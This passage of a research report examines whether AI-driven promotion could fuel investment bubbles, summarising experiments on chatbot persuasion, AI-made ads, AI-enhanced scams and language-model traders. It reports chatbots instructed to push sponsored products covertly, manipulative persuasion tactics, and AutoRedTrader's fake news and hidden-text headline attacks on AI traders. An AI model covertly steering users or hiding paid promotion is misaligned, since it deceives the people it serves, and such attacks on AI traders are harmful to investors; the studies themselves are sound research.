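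It is weaker for the largest ones. The contest gives every promoter an equal share, whereas stories that spread by word of mouth are very unequal, and one with $R$ above 1 can spread much further than thousands of others. Suppose one promotion in a thousand starts a story like that, by luck. With 10 promotions a year, there is a 1% chance of at least one in a given year. With 100 it is nearly 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. More attempts could then produce many tiny failures and occasionally a big mania that would not otherwise have started. This holds only if the extra noise doesn't lower every story's chance of catching on. If ten times as many promotions made each one a tenth as likely to take off, big manias would be no more common than before. None of the models determines how much that chance would fall, and this number probably matters more than any other in the argument.

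The contest also gives a rough estimate of how much promotion can amplify a boom that something else has started. If a general boom quadruples $V$, the number of promoters and the money each attracts both double, across the whole market at once. The number of promoters rises from 10 to 20 if the entry cost is $10,000, and from 100 to 200 if it is $100.

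## Experiments on how well AI sells, and at what cost

Theory doesn't settle how many more people respond when AI does the selling, or how much each response costs the promoter. Researchers have measured both, mostly with books, banner advertisements and political opinions, and occasionally with investments. The results depend heavily on whether the AI holds a conversation or just makes an advertisement.

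### Selling in conversation

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Because the selection was random, sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and a shopper who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

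The researchers split the shoppers into five groups of about 400. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of the results. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models from early 2026. The last column below shows the share of the books each shopper named as promoted that were in fact promoted, averaged across shoppers. Shoppers who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

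| What the shopper met | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Swapping the search page for a chatbot made little difference to how many shoppers picked a sponsored book. The share jumped when the researchers told the model to sell, by about the same amount for all five models. An explicit warning label lowered it only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could easily be chance. Concealment reduced the chatbot's success rate by a third, but the rate was still well above the search page's.

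The experiment had no human salesperson, and the search page had no sales pitch. The comparison therefore measures how much persuasion adds to a neutral listing, which may be much more than AI adds to human persuasion.

The models sold sponsored books partly by talking down the alternatives. They almost always praised sponsored books in superlatives and spent 67 more words on them on average, while other books got caveats or a brief, unenthusiastic description. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had criticised the others. Extra praise made no measurable difference, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got it. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these findings are only correlations. A seller can use this tactic only if it also writes the descriptions of the alternatives. The owner of an investment chatbot can do this, but someone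 promoting a crypto token on social media usually can't, because the promoters of other tokens write their own posts.

After choosing, each shopper could keep the book or take $1 instead. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet around two thirds of shoppers took the dollar. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the money. The share who kept their book ranged from 30% to 39% across the groups, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would raise this share. They interpret the lack of difference as evidence of real conviction, since people steered by the AI valued their choice as much as people who had chosen freely. That seems fair, but there is also no sign in these figures that persuasion made anyone want a book more.

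Suppose 35% of shoppers keep whichever book they chose. Out of 100 people using search, 8 end up with a sponsored book and 27 with another one. Out of 100 using the persuasive chatbot, 21 end up with a sponsored book and 14 with another. Sales of sponsored books nearly triple, while total sales stay at 35. The experiment was too small to rule out a rise of three or four percentage points in total sales, but it does rule out anything like a tripling. An AI that sold investments this way would mostly move money from one asset to another, much as promoters do in the contest for a fixed sum.

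### Advertisements people scroll past

Most promotion is a picture and a line of text, and here AI has roughly matched human designers, with a few larger gains.

The largest dataset comes from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. In July 2023 it gave its advertisers a free tool that makes images with Stable Diffusion and captions with GPT-3.5. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, compared 4,633 "sibling" ads, which the same advertiser had launched on the same day, in the same campaign, for the same product, some with AI-made images and some without. About a sixth of the ads were in personal finance. People clicked on ads with AI images 0.76% of the times they were shown, compared with 0.65% for ads without them, a relative difference of about 17%.

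However, some campaigns attract more clicks than others whatever picture they use. When Exner and colleagues compared AI images only with other images from the same campaign, the gap disappeared. With full controls, they estimate that AI images get 4% fewer clicks, with a margin of error from 13% fewer to 6% more. The study wasn't a randomised trial, because advertisers chose which images to make and Taboola's software determined who saw them.

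The average combines opposite results for images that looked human and images that looked artificial. Exner and colleagues paid people to guess whether each image was AI-made, and the guesses were often wrong. AI-made images got about 33% more clicks than human-made ones when both looked entirely human, but about 21% fewer when both looked entirely artificial. The tool used Stable Diffusion 2, an old model that often garbled text, so a promoter using a current model could probably get more clicks with AI-made images than with human-made ones.

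Researchers at New York University and Emory University found that ads AI made from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while AI edits of human-made ads brought no significant improvement, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. The field test ran on Google's display network, which puts banners on millions of websites and apps, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

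A gain of 19% is valuable to an advertiser, since the same budget buys 19% more clicks, but it is small in absolute terms. Starting from Taboola's click rate of 0.65%, it would mean about 7.7 clicks per 1,000 showings instead of 6.5.

Other trials found no gain. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes a test on the social network X that compared ads made by human pairs with ads made by people working with an AI partner. Across 4.9 million showings and 7,546 clicks, there was no overall difference in performance between the two groups of ads. An AI rating tool had scored the human–AI ads higher on text and expected clicks, so a promoter who used it to choose between ads would have expected an improvement that the test did not find.

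That matters for optimised marketing, which needs real responses to learn from. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built a system that tests AI-made images as it goes and uses the results to find better ones. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports that the system beat human designers on Instagram. Of all these trials, this one comes closest to what a determined promoter would do, although it covers only one outdoor-activities company, and marketers vetted the designs first.

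Personalisation has so far brought modest gains. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared AI-written and human-written ads aimed at particular personality traits. When people had to choose among four ads, the two AI ads got 51.14% of the clicks and the two human ads got 48.86%. The AI ad for neuroticism did better than the human one (24.93% against 17.04%), but the AI ad for openness did worse (26.21% against 31.82%).

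In a larger trial, Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor sent marketing messages over WhatsApp to more than 21,000 customers of an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. Zaino reports in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* that videos in which an AI avatar spoke to each customer individually had a click rate 9.4% higher than personalised images and 6.5% higher than a generic video. The second comparison is the better test of personalisation, because both ads were videos. Kumar and Kapoor wonder whether people clicked out of curiosity about the technology, which would wear off as such videos became common.

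Clicks also do not always lead to purchases. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports trials at an online retailer in which AI-made marketing content brought in more customers. But when the retailer used AI to write product titles for its Google advertisements, sales did not change significantly, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. An investment promoter who looked only at clicks could overestimate how much AI had increased sales.

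Several of these results come from companies with a stake in the outcome. A firm that makes AI videos took part in the WhatsApp trial, and Taboola benefits if advertisers use its tool. Academic partners reduce the risk of biased reporting, but companies still choose which trials to host and have more reason to choose those they expect to favour them. It is therefore significant that the independent-minded analysis of Taboola's data found parity where the raw figures showed a 17% advantage.

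### What one persuaded person costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, calculated how much it costs to persuade one American voter. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total, and found that a chatbot changed opinions about as much as a human on video did. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video immediately raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

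A campaign has to buy the attention that survey participants are required to give. For video ads, Chen and colleagues assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 showings, or 5 cents each. They asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain on YouTube and used the lowest answer, 1%. On that assumption, the lasting effect of 5 percentage points shrinks to 0.05 points, so winning one voter takes 2,000 showings and costs $100.

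They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. Spending $199.74 produced 55 conversations, at $3.63 each, and running the AI added 5 cents to each. If one conversation in 20 wins a voter, each voter costs 20 times $3.68, or about $74. Offering people $1 to take part brought this down to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, brought it down to $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.

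The AI therefore accounts for 5 cents of a $3.68 conversation. If the AI were free, the cost per voter would fall by $1. Almost all the rest was spent on getting someone to start talking. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

The comparison with $100 is much shakier, because Chen and colleagues cut the effect of video ads to 1% of the survey result and left the chatbot's at 100%. They acknowledge this and warn that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect. The typical expert thought that 14% of the ad effect would survive. Applying that figure changes the ranking:

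| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per voter, video ads | Cost per voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ads 1%, chatbot 100% (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Ads 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |

The last row is only an illustration, because nobody asked the experts about chatbots. The finding that AI is cheaper rests on the most pessimistic of 12 guesses about ordinary advertising. None of those guesses affects the finding that attention costs far more than text.

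This complicates the idea that AI makes promotion cheap, because cheaper text cuts only a small part of the bill. Advertising space also gets more expensive when more people want it, and Chen and colleagues note that prices tend to rise as an election approaches. If AI made every investment ad a little more profitable, promoters would bid more for the same space, and some of their savings would go to the platforms.

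Promoters can avoid paying for ads in two ways. They can post through automated accounts, which Chen and colleagues didn't test, though they acknowledge that flooding social media may be more cost-effective than a chatbot. They can also reach people in conversations they are already having. On the assumptions above, if each conversation costs only the 5 cents needed to run it, persuading one person costs $1 instead of $74. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content inside AI assistants. Promoters would still have to pay the assistant's owner, who could charge as much as the access was worth to the promoters, so the saving might go to the owner.

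If it cost an investment promoter $74 to recruit each buyer, and the promoter gained 10 cents for every dollar a buyer put in, the average recruit would have to invest at least $740 for the promoter to break even. This is only a rough guide, because voters aren't investors and saying yes in a survey costs nothing.

### When the product is an investment

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian market regulator, tested AI-made investment pitches in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024). Its researchers gave each of 2,010 Canadians an imaginary $10,000 to divide among three legitimate offers and three scams on a mock social media feed. One group saw conventional scams with bad grammar, and another saw versions that the researchers had improved with cheap AI tools. The AI corrected and sharpened the text of a fund offer. The researchers also added a polished video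 with a fake expert to a crypto scam and changed a pitch for a trading robot into one for an AI-driven trading algorithm.

People put an average of $4,361 into the conventional scams and $5,328 into the AI-enhanced ones, or 22% more. Someone splitting the money equally among the six offers would have put $5,000 into scams. So participants were slightly better than chance at avoiding the conventional scams and slightly worse than chance at avoiding the AI-enhanced ones.

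Knowing about finance offered little protection. Among people who answered all three questions in a financial quiz correctly, the amount going to scams rose from $3,930 to $5,379 when the scams were AI-enhanced. People who already owned investments put in 30% more, compared with about 13% more for those who didn't. The OSC warns that these subgroups are too small for firm conclusions, but one plausible explanation is that experienced people had relied on clumsy writing as a warning sign, which the AI removed.

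The trial doesn't isolate the AI's contribution very well. A human copy editor could have fixed the grammar too, and the trading robot's new pitch advertised a different product. The legitimate offers also kept their original wording. If honest firms had polished their ads with the same tools, they might have won back some of the money.

Participants also had to invest the whole $10,000, so the trial could show money moving from honest offers to dishonest ones, but not people investing money they would otherwise have kept. Bubbles depend on people investing that extra money or concentrating their existing money in one asset.

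A newer experiment did leave people free to keep some money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, about a third of them in a financial task. These participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Then some talked to the AI, which argued for one of the funds, while others read cards that favoured one. Everyone then divided the money again.

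Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 62% to 65% switched after talking to the AI, compared with 35% after reading the cards. Everyone then got a small real-money bonus, $1 in the American version, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. Between 60% and 62% of the people who had talked to the AI staked at least some of it, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards.

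The gap was nearly 30 points in stated choices but 8 to 10 points when people could keep the money. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because the first leaves out people who agreed with the pitch from the start. The second is still among the best evidence that AI persuasion can not only change what people pick but also increase how much they invest, an effect Salvi and colleagues did not find with books.

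The stake was tiny, however. Participants believed that the bonus would double, stay the same or halve, depending on how their strategy would have done in past markets. If those outcomes were equally likely, $1 would become about $1.17 on average, so staking it was not reckless. The AI could also answer questions, which the cards could not, so some of its advantage may come from helping people understand the task. Google DeepMind, which makes the model, ran the study, but the result does not make its product look good.

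The researchers tested two versions of the AI, each with a fund to promote. They instructed one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone. In a parallel task about public policy, the version told to manipulate used such tactics in 30% of its messages and the other in 9%. Yet people were about equally likely to switch funds or stake the bonus after talking to either version. A regulator that policed only lies and pressure would therefore miss much of the effect. The AI also argued for the steady fund with some people and the risky one with others, so persuasive AI will push people towards hot assets only if its owner wants it to.

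### Warnings and lasting effects

Labels worked very differently from one experiment to another, partly because they told people different things. "Sponsored" labels, which disclose payment, hardly affected the readers choosing books. In the NYU and Emory test, telling people that AI had made an ad cut clicks by 31.5% compared with unlabelled human ads. If the labelled ads would otherwise have achieved the full 19% gain, the label reduced their clicks by 42%. Chen and colleagues found no such penalty when their chatbot disclosed that it was an AI. People may skip an off-putting banner more readily than they dismiss an argument they have already begun to follow. None of these tests involved a real investment, and labelling an ad as AI-made does not tell investors whether the asset is any good.

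Warnings about fraud itself worked better. The OSC showed one group a post about the common signs of a scam before they saw the offers, which reduced the amount they put into AI-enhanced scams by 10%. A mock browser tool that flagged suspicious posts reduced it by 31%, to $3,682, which was still more than a third of the money.

The browser tool also flagged one of the legitimate offers, as a real detector sometimes would. That offer attracted about $1,057, less than the average of $1,227 per flagged scam. Whether a flag was red (high risk) or yellow (medium risk) made little difference. If people treat every flag alike, a tool that makes many mistakes could do real harm to honest firms, giving them good reason to oppose it.

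People can also learn from finding out that someone has manipulated them. Salvi and colleagues told their shoppers which books were sponsored and offered them the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance. Most people who had kept a book still kept it. But this was one revelation about a cheap book, and an investor who had lost savings might react far more strongly the next time.

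None of these experiments followed people through repeated pitches and losses. The OSC notes that the benefit of advance warnings generally fades with time, so regulators would have to keep repeating them. Persuasion also faded in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, where more than half of the immediate effect had gone after five weeks. Five weeks is plenty of time to sell someone a share, but if investors' enthusiasm faded as quickly, a promoter would have to keep finding new buyers or hope that a rising price kept the old ones interested.

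## Laboratory markets with human and AI traders

When participants in the OSC's trial put imaginary money into a scam, no price moved, so nobody could gain by investing first. In laboratory markets, participants trade with each other for real money, so their trades move prices and early buyers can gain.

### A share whose value anyone can calculate

The standard design comes from *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Williams, Suchanek and Smith, 1988). About ten people receive some cash and some shares and trade for 15 rounds, or 30 in some sessions. At the end of each round, every share pays the same dividend, which the experimenter draws at random from a distribution that everybody knows. After the last dividend the share is worthless. If the average dividend is $\bar d$ and there are $T$ rounds, the fundamental value in round $t$ is

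$$V_t = (T - t + 1)\,\bar d$$

Suppose dividends average 24 cents. A share is worth $3.60 with 15 dividends left, $1.92 with eight left, and 24 cents with one left.

In the last round, nobody should pay much more than 24 cents for a share. Since everybody can see this, nobody should pay much more than 48 cents in the round before, and the same reasoning leads back to $3.60 in the first round. But the argument only works if traders trust one another to follow it. Someone who knows that a share is worth $3 may still pay $4 for it, hoping to sell it for $4.50. Traders as a group can't gain from such resales, because dividends are the only money that comes in.

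In 14 of the 22 sessions, prices rose well above value and then crashed. Williams and colleagues also found that the numbers of bids and offers helped predict the next price. When the two were equal, the price tended to fall by about one average dividend per round, as the theory says it should. When bids outnumbered offers, the next price was higher than it would have been after such a fall. They attribute the extra bids to traders' own expectations of a price rise.

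No promoter took part and nobody had inside information, so people can evidently produce a bubble just by guessing what others will pay. Bubbles already formed in 64% of sessions, so promotion in such a market could increase their frequency by at most a little over half, although it could also make each one bigger.

Many later experiments have found the same result. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers on this design. Bubbles also appeared in *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets*, where a firm run by either a robot or a participant sold goods in a second laboratory market, and dividends depended on its profits.

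### What experience does

Experience is the best-established remedy for laboratory bubbles. Prices usually rise far above value the first time people trade, but the bubbles shrink or disappear once the same people have repeated the same market a few times. Porter and Smith's *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* reports that, in the experiments up to that time, only experience shared by the whole group had reliably brought prices down to value. One experienced trader among newcomers may do better by buying into the boom than by trading against it. Even shared experience may not be enough, according to a later study, *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*.

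Laboratory experience is also unusually concentrated, because the same people trade the same asset several times in quick succession. Outside the laboratory, a new mania usually involves a new asset and many new buyers. Even if cheap marketing is not especially persuasive, it could keep the average buyer inexperienced by continually bringing in first-time investors.

Warnings and trading rules can also help. In one experiment with large groups, after the price had strayed from value, researchers told randomly chosen participants that the asset was overpriced. Large bubbles still formed, but the news could spread and stop people from settling on a shared expectation of rising prices. In another experiment, prices stopped running up and crashing when traders could sell short but couldn't borrow to buy, which fits theories that bubbles depend on a lack of short sellers.

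### AI traders who ignore the crowd

Researchers have tested AI traders in two ways, one of which looks at herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models a herding task that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had earlier given to 32 finance professionals in London.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each of eight traders can get a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the hint, they state what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A computer then picks one trader, carries out that trader's decision in public and adjusts the price. This repeats until all eight have had a turn. A buyer earns the asset's true value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the true value.

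Asking traders what they would do with a good hint and with a bad one shows who is herding. A trader who would buy on the good hint and sell on the bad one is using the hint, but one who would buy either way after others have mostly bought is herding.

In the first version, the price takes full account of every trade, so copying is never profitable. In the second, the pricing rule allows for an 85% chance that nothing has happened to the asset and that earlier traders acted at random. Traders who receive a hint know that something has happened, so the price moves too little and copying can be profitable. The table excludes traders who would have stayed out whatever the hint, plain errors, and one-way trades when there was no majority to follow.

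| Decision | Professionals, version 1 | AI, version 1 | Professionals, version 2 | AI, version 2 | AI told when copying pays, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the hint both ways | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Uses one hint, stays out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Follows the crowd regardless | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Trades against the crowd regardless | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 7% |

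Hansen and Lee suggest that there might be fewer bubbles if investors relied more on AI advice. But in a 2026 presentation they added figures for how often the professionals followed or opposed the crowd, and these make the gap between the professionals and AI look modest. The professionals followed the crowd in only about one decision in 20, so there was little herding for AI to remove.

The models' independence also came partly from a mistake. They usually valued the asset using only their own hint, at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, and ignored what earlier trades had revealed. With the price at 15.52, one AI trader chose to buy even on a bad hint, because 30 is more than 15.52. Taking the earlier selling into account would have given a value of about 7. In the second version, following the crowd would have been the best choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never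 did it.

The models almost never followed the crowd, even when Hansen and Lee told them to act as a professional trader or a payoff-maximising robot, or raised the pay to a million pounds per unit of profit. Crowd-following became common only when the instructions stated when it was the best choice. It then rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and average expected earnings nearly quadrupled. A bank that tuned a model for profit might produce the same change.

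Models that ignore the crowd can still act alike. In the second version, three of the four models followed their hints every time. If those hints had all come from the same news story, the models would have made the same trade, yet this measure would have counted every decision as independent. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave aside this shared-model herding.

Presentation can also mislead a model. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, and explained this clearly, a quarter of all decisions were backwards. All of these errors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as before. The colour change also led Llama 3 to follow the crowd at times, which brought crowd-following to about 9% of the four models' decisions when copying could be profitable.

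### AI markets that overshoot

In the other kind of test, AI traders set prices among themselves. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models, running markets made up of 20 copies of a single model. Each copy started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 20 rounds, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend was 0.7, so a share was worth $0.7/0.05 = 14$ throughout, and the models' instructions included this figure.

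Averaged over all the models, the price still rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, but results varied widely between models. The price typically differed from the value by about 11 in markets of Llama 3.1 70B and by about 10 in markets of GPT-4o mini. In markets of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, it matched the value almost exactly. Llama 3.3 is a later version of Llama 3.1, so a routine update can make a model much less prone to bubbles, or perhaps more prone.

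Much of the trading resembled human trading. For every extra percentage point the price rose in the latest round, the traders raised their forecasts of the return over the next ten rounds by 0.4 to 0.6 points, although the shares' underlying value never changed. An excess of bids over offers predicted a price rise, as it had with people in 1988. The traders also wrote notes before each decision. When the price was above 14, they more often wrote that the shares were overpriced and that they planned to sell them on to somebody else.

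Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which participants only forecast prices. Six advisers to imaginary pension funds each predict the next period's price, and a computer works out today's price from the average of their forecasts:

$$p_t = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}$$

Here 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate, so the fundamental value is $3/0.05 = 60$. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, and 193 if everyone forecasts 200. A shared optimistic forecast is therefore nearly accurate, and participants earn more when their forecasts are more accurate.

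Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the value, for at least three periods. In an earlier experiment with people, five of six markets produced one. The value never changed here, so participants could not have overlooked a fall in value each round, as critics might suspect happened in the 1988 design.

Of the 15 AI models, five produced bubbles, four of them every time. Three priced the asset at or very near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles, but nearly all their forecasts were biased. Greater ability did not consistently prevent bubbles. Qwen3-14B produced them in all 20 of its markets with reasoning switched on, and in none with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that to produce a bubble, a forecaster must be capable enough to extrapolate a trend, but not so capable that it works out the asset's value and sticks to it.

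AI bubbles also had a different shape. Human bubbles took about 16 periods to peak and then lost half their height in three. Qwen3-14B's bubbles peaked after about seven periods and then took nearly nine to lose half their height. If real AI traders behaved like this, regulators would have less time to notice a boom.

Results from markets of identical traders may be a poor guide to real markets, where many models and people trade together. Saxena and colleagues mixed six models, only two of which had produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. A bubble formed in about half of the 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm. Models that had always forecast 60 when trading with their own copies began to follow the trend in the mixed market.

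When Saxena and colleagues put a single GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B, it calmed the market somewhat but earned an average of 320 points per period, against 406 for its neighbours. A single Gemini 3 Flash predicted what the others would forecast, made the price swings sharper and earned 536, against 388 for its neighbours. Steadying the price was therefore less profitable than amplifying its swings, much like the predicament of the rational investors in De Long and colleagues' model, who bet only modestly against noise traders.

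A market with six participants is very small, however. If five forecast 60 and someone persuades the sixth to forecast 1,000, the price rises from 60 to 209. With 1,000 participants of equal weight, persuading one of them would raise it by less than 1. Large groups of people have produced bubbles too, but a promoter in a large market would have to persuade far more people to start one.

### Why the same model passes one test and fails another

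The choice of models can't fully explain why Hansen and Lee found so little herding while others found bubbles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never followed the crowd in Hansen and Lee's main tests, but when Ouyang and Sui had 20 copies of it trade with each other, the price differed from the asset's value of 14 by about 5.

How traders make money matters more. In the herding task, each trader acts once and then collects the asset's true value. They gain nothing if the price rises later, so they have no reason to pay more than they think the asset is worth. In Ouyang and Sui's market, a trader can profit by buying at 18 and selling at 20. In the forecasting market, anyone who still predicts 60 when the price is 600 earns nothing, even though 60 is the correct value.

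Hansen and Lee's experiment is therefore a good test of whether AI traders would start an informational cascade, but it can't show whether they would join a boom they expected to continue.

Results for individual models differ between the two market designs. GPT-4o mini caused some of the worst mispricing in Ouyang and Sui's experiment, but in Saxena and colleagues' experiment it overpriced the asset by an average of 26% and never produced a bubble. One experiment is therefore not enough to classify a model as stable or bubble-prone. Real trading during chatbot outages is better evidence of what happens when investors rely on these tools.

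### Running for the exit

Bubbles end when many people sell, and AI investors might also do that together. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, tested this with an imaginary fund of 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. To pay each of them, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so every withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. If $W$ investors leave, each one who stays gets

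$$\frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

where $\theta$ measures how well the fund's investments are doing. With $\theta$ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all the other 29 do. Both staying and leaving can therefore be sensible, depending on what everyone else does.

Anand and colleagues used separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model to play the 30 investors. All the copies left when the fund was clearly weak and stayed when it was clearly strong. When its strength was in between, they split, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Some copies predicted that the others would stay, and some predicted that they would leave. So investors using the same model don't always act alike, at least when they have no information about what the others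 will do.

Anand and colleagues also tested simpler AI programs that learn by trial and error, a method already common in automated trading, and these did worse. When the fund could fail completely, they withdrew even from funds strong enough that staying was better whatever the others did. A loss lowered a program's estimate of the payoff from staying, so it stayed less often and had few chances to correct an estimate that was too low. The language models, which calculated average payoffs, hardly reacted to the added risk.

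These are runs on a fund with no market price, so they bear on how a bubble might end, not on how one starts. The language models split because they had no common reason to expect either outcome. A public message, such as a widely read rumour, might have given them one, but Anand and colleagues did not test this.

### Instructions, false news and the missing promoter

These experiments test trading but not marketing, because none of them includes a promoter. The participants in the forecasting market can't communicate, and Ouyang and Sui's traders don't know who is on the other side of a trade. A direct test of marketing would be easy to design. Researchers could run pairs of identical markets, let someone who already owns many shares send messages in one market of each pair, and compare the prices. Adding rival promoters would show whether their messages cancel out.

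The nearest substitute is to change the traders' instructions, as Ouyang and Sui did to encourage each of 20 habits of mind in some markets and discourage it in others. They don't state the units of their results, but the figures look like average prices, with the true value at 14.

| Habit | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era has begun | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Chasing price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
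| Riding the bubble to resell later | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Following other traders | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Disliking losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| *No added instruction* | *17.0* | *17.0* |

Encouraging traders to follow the herd had little effect, but encouraging them to believe in a new era, the classic story of a boom, nearly tripled overpricing, from about 3 to 8.5. Yet the traders' notes mentioned a new era hardly more often during bubbles than at other times. It seems that traders seldom came up with the story themselves but acted on it when someone supplied it.

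These results are a warning about promoters, with two large qualifications. Every trader in the market received the instruction, whereas an advertisement reaches only some traders. The instruction also came from the operator, whom these models are built to obey, while an advertisement comes from a stranger. The results therefore apply most directly to a company that controls the hidden instructions of a popular trading assistant and profits when a particular asset's price rises.

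Instructions can also calm a market. Encouraging traders to dislike losses lowered the average price to 14.1, almost exactly the true value. Among the instructions that discouraged a habit, the most effective was to anchor on the fundamental value rather than past prices. It cut the average price from 17.0 to 14.7, removing about three quarters of the overpricing. People seem to need several crashes to learn this, but an operator can give the instruction to every copy of a model at once. This assumes that somebody knows the fundamental value. The experimenters did, but nobody knows it for a real technology company during a boom.

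Outside messages have also had some effect on AI traders. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes AutoRedTrader, a system that writes fake financial news and uses an AI trader's reactions to make the news more effective. Of the fake items, 69% reached the trader's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In another test covered by the survey, altering headlines on a single day with look-alike letters and hidden text reduced annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. AutoRedTrader is close to optimised marketing aimed at a machine, but these figures measure changes in a trader's decisions and don't include any effect on the market price or on what other traders did next.

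## Market data on paid promotion: press hype, stock spam and influencers

Unlike the laboratory markets, real markets have had plenty of promoters, and researchers can match some of their messages with prices. The closest precedent for AI's near-free messages is the stock spam of the mid-2000s, emails that urged millions of strangers to buy an obscure share. There is also evidence from newspapers, company advertising and social media influencers, some of it on much larger markets.

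### Emails at almost no cost

Stock spam was usually a pump-and-dump of a tiny company's shares, carried out by email. Email was already cheap, and from about 2002 spammers cut the cost further by infecting other people's computers with viruses and sending it through them. The fraud was also hard to trace because victims bought the shares through their own brokers, so the spammer didn't have to collect money from them as someone selling pills by email does. In March 2007 the SEC (2007), the American market regulator, cited an estimate of 100 million stock spam emails a week.

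For *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) searched 1.8 million spam messages, nearly all from a newsgroup where users reported spam. They used software to pick out 75,415 that contained the word "stock" and something resembling a ticker symbol, then checked these by hand and found more than 500 promoted shares. They compared 304 of them with 525 unpromoted shares, using prices from January 2004 to July 2005. Almost all traded on Pink Sheets, a quotation service that set no real standards for the companies it listed, and the promoted shares cost 67 cents on average.

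Frieder and Zittrain treated each run of emails about a share as one campaign and the day with the most emails as its peak. The table covers the more intensive campaigns.

| Period | Promoted shares | Unpromoted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the first email to the peak | +4.29% | +0.63% |
| Peak to two days after the last email | −5.37% | +1.32% |
| Whole period | −2.03% | +1.12% |

A spammer who bought the day before the campaign and sold at the peak would have gained 4.29% on average in roughly two days, before costs. Someone who bought at the peak and sold two days after the emails stopped would have lost 5.37%. Results varied so much between campaigns that the spammer's true average gain could plausibly have been from under 2% to nearly 7%. Across all 680 campaigns, the evidence that promoted shares rose more than unpromoted ones is borderline, but the evidence that they then did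 worse is strong.

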